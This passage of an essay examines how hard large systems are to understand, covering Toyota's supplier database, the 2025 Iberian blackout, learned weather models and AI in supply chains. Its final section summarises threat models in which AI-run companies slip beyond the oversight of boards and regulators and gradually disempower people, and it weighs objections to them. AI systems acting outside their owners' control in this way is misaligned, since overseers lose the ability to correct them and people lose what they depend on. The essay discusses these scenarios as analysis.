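A single company can ask its suppliers for facts that tax records lack. Toyota began doing so after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in northeastern Japan. The Japan Times' *Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains* (2019) reports that the company needed weeks just to confirm the damage to its suppliers. Production stopped for two weeks and stayed low for another six months. One of the biggest problems, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *How Toyota's supply chain helped it weather the chip shortage*, was the three-month shutdown of a single plant owned by the chipmaker Renesas.

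In 2013, Toyota and its direct suppliers built a database called Rescue, which shows the supply network behind each component. For a car light, according to S&T Office Tokyo's article *Rescue*, the database lists the suppliers of the lens, surface treatment, resin, paint and additives, and where their factories are. The article says 400,000 parts suppliers are registered. Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Tracking 13,000 Suppliers in Japan*, which relies on the newspaper Nikkei, gives a far lower number but adds that the tracking covers about 30,000 factories and reaches suppliers ten steps removed from Toyota. The two counts presumably measure different things.

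When a strong earthquake hit Niigata Prefecture in June 2019, Toyota took half a day to establish the state of its suppliers, compared with several weeks after the 2011 disaster. This comparison overstates how much the database helped, because the 2011 disaster was much larger and no supplier was damaged in Niigata.

SCDigest reports that Toyota's map of its supply chain had gaps because, in an early round, about half of its more than 500 direct suppliers in Japan refused for competitive reasons to reveal their own suppliers. Information from the other half led to about 1,500 production sites. A Toyota executive considered about 300 of these to be at risk, and those 300 were the only source of almost 1,000 parts.

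An accurate map of a supply chain can also leave out the event that disrupts it. In October 2025, after the Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants. Many of Nexperia's chips cost only a few cents, but cars can't be finished without them, and within weeks Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico. A good supplier database could have shown a carmaker which of its parts contained these chips, but not that two governments were about to quarrel over them.

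### Twenty-four seconds on the Spanish grid

A power grid should be much easier to follow than a supply chain, because engineers designed its parts, the same few physical laws govern all of them, and meters measure what they do. In each country, one or a few operators oversee the high-voltage lines, and in Spain the operator is Red Eléctrica. Even so, a blackout on 28 April 2025 cut power to continental Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people. The last customers waited about 17 hours for power to return.

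The cause was excessive voltage, which had not caused a European blackout in this way before. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage, and lightly loaded lines tend to produce one. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb some of the surplus. If the voltage rises too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage. Any that were absorbing reactive power stop doing so, which raises the voltage further and can make more generators disconnect.

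ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators on its inquiry, gives the sequence of events. A megawatt (MW) can power several hundred homes or more.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
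| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Only 24 seconds passed between the first event and the last, too little time for any operator to work out what was happening and respond. Spain's shunt reactors had to be switched on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use. An automatic defense cut off customers, but it could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage.

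Several reasonable decisions had contributed to this. Earlier that day, the voltage and power on the grid had begun to swing. Operators followed a procedure that the French and Spanish had agreed on in advance. It calmed the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though not yet beyond the permitted range. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, because the rules required nothing else. Some conventional power stations that were supposed to control the voltage did so less than the operator expected.

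ENTSO-E concludes that the Iberian blackout had no single root cause. Each step in the failure is ordinary engineering that a patient reader can follow, but it was hard to foresee how the steps would combine. Joan Groizard, Spain's secretary of state for energy, told a parliamentary inquiry that nobody had imagined poor voltage control could bring down the entire system, according to Diario Córdoba's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) ("Government clears the CNMC of blame for the blackout"). However, UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research center, describes the conditions as challenging but not unexpected or unmanageable.

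### Eleven months to explain half a minute

The inquiry began two weeks after the blackout. Its panel published an account of the events on 3 October 2025 and an analysis of the causes on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that the first stage alone used more than 300 gigabytes of data and involved more than 75 experts. The final report is 472 pages long.

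Investigators of the Iberian blackout spent some of their time obtaining data. Grid operators in Portugal and France delivered theirs promptly, but several local network companies and power producers in Spain did not. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that some of their information was still missing when the first report came out. In power grids, as in supply networks, the data belong to firms that may have reasons to withhold them.

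Other data had been lost or never recorded. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not determine why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault records. The panel also could not be sure of the order of many events, because they happened within a short time and the clocks that recorded them did not all agree closely enough. It warned that its list of disconnections might be incomplete. According to pv magazine, the local network companies had no data on the actual output of installations below 1 MW, which are mostly rooftop solar panels. Two makers of solar equipment volunteered totals for their own devices.

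These gaps affect the details more than the main conclusion. The panel knew the physical laws, so it could estimate much of what it had not measured and calculate what would have happened under different conditions. UKERC quotes the panel's finding that the Iberian grid would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning at the same speed. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia. Diem and colleagues could not answer such what-if questions about Hungary with the same confidence, because no physical law determines how long a factory can manage without a supplier.

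Agreement about how the blackout happened hasn't settled who was responsible. Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed power plants for failing to control the voltage and for disconnecting when they should not have. The big electricity companies blame Red Eléctrica. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) ("Big power companies keep blaming REE for the blackout"), the head of their association says Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, despite earlier warnings about voltage. Both accounts can be accurate. If several failures had to coincide, preventing any one of them might have prevented the blackout, and tracing the events can't establish which failures somebody had a duty to prevent.

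That is now a matter for Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) ("The CNMC has already calculated the first penalties for the blackout") reported on 3 December that the regulator was preparing the penalties for minor violations. The CNMC treats only three cases as very serious, those against the power company Iberdrola, the nuclear operator ANAT and Red Eléctrica's parent company. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) ("The CNMC's fines for the great blackout") reports that the regulator expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last.

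The regulator has also warned that nobody has ever fully tested the procedure for restarting the Spanish grid after a blackout (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). A full test would presumably require cutting power to the whole country. People who study a grid or an economy mostly have to wait for a failure, whereas researchers can rerun a neural network as often as they like and change one number at a time.

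### How far the parts can be studied separately

People can follow a large system piece by piece if it is nearly decomposable, like Simon's building, in which one thermometer per room is enough. The European grid was nearly decomposable at the largest scale when the Iberian grid collapsed in April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* found no significant disturbance in the rest of the continent, apart from a small area of southwestern France that had trouble very briefly. Engineers can therefore study the Iberian collapse without modeling Poland's grid.

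This separation occurred even though the grids interact strongly. On an ordinary day, generators from Portugal to Poland turn in step. The rest of Europe escaped the collapse because the lines to Spain disconnected. No similar disconnection occurred inside the peninsula, and the Portuguese grid collapsed together with the Spanish one, although no generator in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18.

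The obvious way to simplify a supply network is to group firms by industry, and economists have long used tables of what each industry buys from the others. Diem and colleagues tested whether such tables are detailed enough. They simulated an 18% loss of production in Hungary's electronic components industry in three ways, by spreading it evenly over all 69 firms, by shutting down one firm, and by cutting another firm's output by 59%. These cases look identical in an industry table, but the damage fell on quite different parts of the economy. Two firms picked at random from this industry have a 56% chance of having no type of supplier in common.

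Industries are therefore poor units for studying an economy in parts, and better ones are hard to find. In Hungary, 94% of firms belong to one connected network. About a quarter of all firms belong to a core in which a chain of sales leads from any firm to any other, so trouble can return to the firm where it started. Still, more than 99.8% of firms could each fail on their own without putting more than 1% of output at risk. Someone who studies a typical bankruptcy can safely ignore most of the economy. This does not work for the few firms whose failure would do the most harm, and identifying them requires a map of the whole network.

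Firms could better protect themselves from each other's failures by keeping larger stocks. A bakery with a month's supply of yeast would have a month to find another yeast maker before the sandwich factory it supplies ran short of bread. But stocks cost money, and companies have spent decades reducing them.

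## Whether AI can understand large systems that people cannot

A computer can keep track of thousands of firms at once, so an AI might understand a supply network or power grid that no person can follow. The best evidence on how AI handles systems of this size comes from weather forecasting, where detailed records go back decades and forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right.

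### Forecasting with and without equations

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. A supercomputer uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the result. Some processes, such as the growth of a single cloud, are too small for the boxes. Modelers represent their effects with estimated values called parameters, as Eos' *Unveiling What's Under the Hood in AI Weather Models* explains.

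A learned model contains no such equations. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and outputs its state six hours from now. Repeating this step extends the forecast to the following days. DeepMind trained the model's 36.7 million weights on about 40 years of past weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that learned models, once trained, can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

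AI weather models still rely on physics-based models in other ways. No set of instruments has measured the whole atmosphere, so the past weather used to train AI models is a reconstruction that a physics-based model produced from scattered observations. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI forecasts also generally start from a description of current conditions that physics-based models helped produce.

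### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a paper in Nature on a model that forecasts hurricanes along with the rest of the world's weather. According to *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and size are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It can also produce 1,000 possible futures for each storm, which helps forecasters judge the chance of a rare but dangerous outcome.

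The model works with data points 28 kilometers apart. Scientists had thought forecasting a storm's strength required much finer detail, because strength depends on small-scale processes near the storm's core. Why such coarse data are enough is an open research question, according to DeepMind.

By early September 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted that year's storm paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that it also predicted paths better than every other publicly available hurricane model. The Atlantic provided little evidence, because the whole season had only 10 named storms and one hurricane, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026).

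That hurricane, Isaias, came in October, after Lowry's count. Conventional models first showed it heading toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the center based its forecast closely on DeepMind's, so comparing the two forecasts no longer compares people with a machine. Forecasters still decide which models to trust, because a model can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, as one of the center's chiefs says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

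Relying on AI hurricane forecasting models makes some meteorologists uneasy. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says that he and his colleagues like to know why an answer is right, but that he doesn't know why with these models.

### Known physics inside learned models

Researchers have begun to look inside learned weather models with methods like those they use on language models. One advantage of studying weather models is that they already know much of the physics a good model should contain.

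*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GraphCast. One feature is active where there are tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. It scored 0.48 at detecting them, where 1 is perfect, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. Two other features track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast received no data on ice extent, so it may have inferred this from the weather, although a correlation can't prove that.

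MacMillan and Ouellette then altered the cyclone feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida (2021). Strengthening the feature slightly made the predicted storm stronger and weakening it made the storm weaker, while the path stayed roughly the same. In a real hurricane, the pull toward the low pressure at the center nearly balances the outward forces on the circling air. The altered storms kept this balance, with faster winds to match the lower pressure. But strengthening the feature by 50% made the storm grow out of control in a way that no real storm could.

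Another team asked which small changes in the weather would most have affected Xynthia, a deadly storm that hit western Europe in 2010. CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025) describes how the researchers used an AI model to calculate the effect of each change in moisture, temperature and wind on the storm's energy 36 hours later. The results formed patterns consistent with those from a physics-based model.

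Different models also seem to build their forecasts in similar ways. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, translated the inner states of three models into weather maps, layer by layer. All three models set out the large-scale patterns first, then added finer detail. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow mostly along lines of equal pressure, because the push from high to low pressure nearly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation. The winds in the maps largely followed this rule from the earliest layers. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, suggest that the models may be solving physical equations, though not the ones meteorologists use. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, people might one day learn those equations from the models.

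Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, studied a feature inside GraphCast that affects its forecasts but does not correspond to weather. The feature is active at the same points of the model's internal grid whatever the weather, and it stayed there when they shifted all the weather patterns to a different longitude. Switching it off raised the error in a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns by 19% two days into the forecast, while switching off another feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. The feature may help carry information between distant regions, but an early test found little support for this. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns of this kind, which have a reliable effect but no satisfactory label.

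People can label a feature inside a model well and still not know how to use it to improve a forecast. GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly hurricanes strengthen, and Gu and Last found a feature associated with convection, the rising of warm, moist air that powers a storm. Amplifying the feature halved the typical error across seven storms, but only when they chose the best amount of amplification for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the amount using the other six storms, the typical error was 7.4 units of pressure, compared with 6.4 for the unaltered model. A simple statistical correction that uses no information about convection reduced it to 2.3.

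### Forecasting well without the butterfly effect

In the atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow fastest at small scales and then spread to larger ones. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. In *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced it in a physically consistent way.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained one network to predict tomorrow's weather from today's and another to predict yesterday's. The first was useful up to 9.1 days ahead, and the second up to 6.5 days back. Physical equations can't predict backward like this, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and calculating backward magnifies every small error until the result is nonsense. The networks may learn weather as one might learn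 a video, which plays equally well in either direction.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to coarse training data. They tested this on a small mathematical system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well, could predict the past, and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data behaved much more like the true system, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

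Real weather models gave a similar result. A version of the model Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time was useful for 9.3 days, while a version that moves one hour at a time was useful for only 2.0 days and showed something closer to a butterfly effect. (The second version takes 24 times as many steps, which also gives its errors more chances to build up.)

Much of the skill of learned models therefore seems to come from a coarse description of the atmosphere. The models represent the average effect of small-scale events on large ones without tracking the small events, much as Israeli and Goldenfeld's rules for blocks of cells don't track single cells. Such a description apparently exists for forecasts several days ahead, and training produced a better one than people had written. The learned description still leaves out some physics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy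 Cascade* reports that some learned models have a realistic total amount of energy but don't transfer it realistically between large and small scales.

### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

David Krakauer heads the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems. In his essay *At the Limits of Thought* (2020), he argued that science may be splitting into accurate machine predictions that nobody can explain and theories that people understand but that predict complex systems poorly. McNoldy's unease about hurricane forecasts is consistent with this argument.

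One objection to the split is that it assumes machines only find correlations, when some may also learn causes. Someone who knew only that a falling barometer predicts a storm might wrongly think that pushing the needle down would cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes predicting what will happen from predicting the effects of an intervention, which requires knowledge of causes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an idealized decision-maker must have learned an approximate model of what causes what if it keeps making nearly the best decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings.

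Accurate prediction in familiar conditions is a much weaker sign of understanding. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their paths well. After further training to predict the forces on the planets, the network gave answers that didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law implied by those answers changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

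AI weather models have had mixed results on "what if" questions. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested four models by giving them perfect values for one quantity, such as temperature or wind, partway through a 60-day forecast. These quantities affect one another in the real atmosphere, so a model that had learned the connections should also predict the others better. Two of the four spread the correction to the other quantities sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails.

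Record-breaking weather is another test, since a model's training data can't include anything as extreme for that place. Zhang and colleagues found that a physics-based model did better than AI on such extremes, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models that give a range of possible outcomes clearly beat the leading physics-based system on record heat. *Beyond the record* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most kinds of weather it examined.

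The choice of scoring method explains much of this disagreement. A single forecast from an AI model tends to fall near the middle of the plausible outcomes, so it rarely predicts a record. Scoring only the days when a record was broken favors models that predict records often, because it ignores their false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the AI models generally came out ahead when false alarms counted more heavily than misses.

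The best weather models thus seem to have learned some causes as well as correlations. That weakens Krakauer's contrast between machines that predict and people who understand, but McNoldy still can't get the explanation out of the model.

### What AI can do with supply chains

No one has reconstructed the past 40 years of the world's supply chains, so AI systems work on pieces of the problem, such as guessing which firms trade with each other. Researchers train a program on known trading links, and it then looks for similar pairs of firms, using facts like their industries and existing partners.

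A program that predicts which firms supply each other can score well on a test and still flag mostly false links, because very few pairs of firms trade. Among 300 million firms there are about 90 million billion possible pairs of supplier and customer, but only about 13 billion real links. Suppose a program recognizes 90% of the real links and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other pairs. It would flag about 12 billion real links and 90 trillion false ones, so only about one flagged pair in 7,700 would be real. Such programs are more useful when people can first narrow the search, for example to the possible suppliers of one car part.

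*Learning Production Functions for Supply Chains with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), by Serina Chang and colleagues, describes a system that infers from firms' purchases and sales which inputs go into which products, as one might work out from a bakery's receipts that bread needs yeast. On real and simulated trade data, it did this 6–50% better than the strongest alternative, and it predicted future transactions 11–62% better. Diem and colleagues lacked this kind of information in Hungary, so they had to assume which supplies each industry could do without.

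Forecasting sales is a more established use. In a 2020 contest to predict Walmart's sales, the winning machine-learning entry was about 22% more accurate than the best standard method, according to Spyros Makridakis and colleagues in *M5 accuracy competition* (2022). Only 7.5% of the teams beat that method.

AI systems can also decide how much stock to order. Business schools teach this problem with the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each see only their own orders and stock. When customers buy slightly more, each player tends to over-order, and the orders reaching the factory swing wildly. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), Carol Long and colleagues report that teams of language models ran this chain at lower cost than teams of students, though the game has only four firms and one product.

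Nobody has shown that any AI system understands a global supply chain as a whole. The main obstacle is still access to data, and a more capable model would not remove it. An AI that reads a company's emails could record some of the local knowledge that Hayek thought was lost in statistics, but the company would have little reason to share that knowledge.

### Limits that machines share

Chaos limits how far ahead any forecaster can predict. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather twice as accurately adds two days of useful forecast, and measuring it 1,000 times as accurately adds about 20. The butterfly effect reduces these gains, because smaller errors grow faster. If the first doubling of accuracy added two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, better measurement could never add more than four days in total.

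Some of the AI models that Selz and Craig tested showed no sign of a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast. The real atmosphere has such a limit, so this is a flaw in the models, and forecasters can't use them to find out what the limit is.

Longer forecasts have to rely on slow influences such as ocean temperatures, and they are much less certain. In August 2026, forecasters at Colorado State University expected the Atlantic hurricane season to have 41% of average activity, measured by the strength and duration of storms. WLRN reports that the season had 16%.

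Supply chains add a difficulty that weather doesn't have, because people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose an AI announces that chips will run short in March. If carmakers respond by ordering substitutes, they prevent the shortage and the forecast is wrong. If the AI announces that supplies will be fine, nobody prepares and the shortage arrives. In this example, neither forecast can come true, however much the AI knows. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast. An AI could then allow for those reactions, for example by forecasting a mild shortage that remains after some firms have prepared. But it would have to know how people will respond, and they may respond differently once they know that an AI is making the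 forecast.

Past data can also become unreliable as a guide when the rules change. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in economic records partly reflect the policies of the time, so they may not hold under a new policy. For example, a model trained on data from years of free trade in chips has little basis for predicting what firms will do under an export ban.

### An economy that AI systems run

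AI could also make the economy harder to follow. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a future "production web" of companies that AI systems run almost entirely. Each company automates its management because its competitors do. The companies trade mostly with one another, so quickly and in such complicated ways that boards and regulators can no longer tell whether the companies serve people. Even if no single AI rebels, the web gradually uses up things that people need to live, and nobody can stop it.

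*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry to governments and culture. These systems serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, people would lose bargaining power and the knowledge of the economy they now get by working in it. In a town where AI ran the mill, bakery and shops, there might be nobody left who knew how the bread was made.

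On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, as trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Regulators had detailed records of the trades but took almost five months to publish their explanation.

Paul Christiano, who helped describe the AI guarding a diamond, objected that Critch's story depends on AI systems not doing what their owners want. If the systems did, shareholders could ask their own AI advisers where the economy was heading and tell their companies to change course. Critch answers that competition can still push everyone toward a result none of them wants. For example, fishing companies could each have an honest adviser and still empty the sea together. Advisers could help the companies negotiate a limit on catches, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

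Another objection is that nobody understands the whole economy now, and people cope through prices, laws and competition. AI-run firms might be easier to inspect than human ones, since a company can record every message its AI systems send, while much of what human managers know is never written down. These records help only if regulators can obtain them and have AI they trust to read them.

People can also limit some dangers without fully understanding them. A month after the 2010 crash, US regulators had not yet explained it, but they began to halt trading for five minutes in any large company's shares if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. A similar pause would be harder to impose on firms that deliver food or medicine, because people would still need those supplies while investigators looked for the cause.
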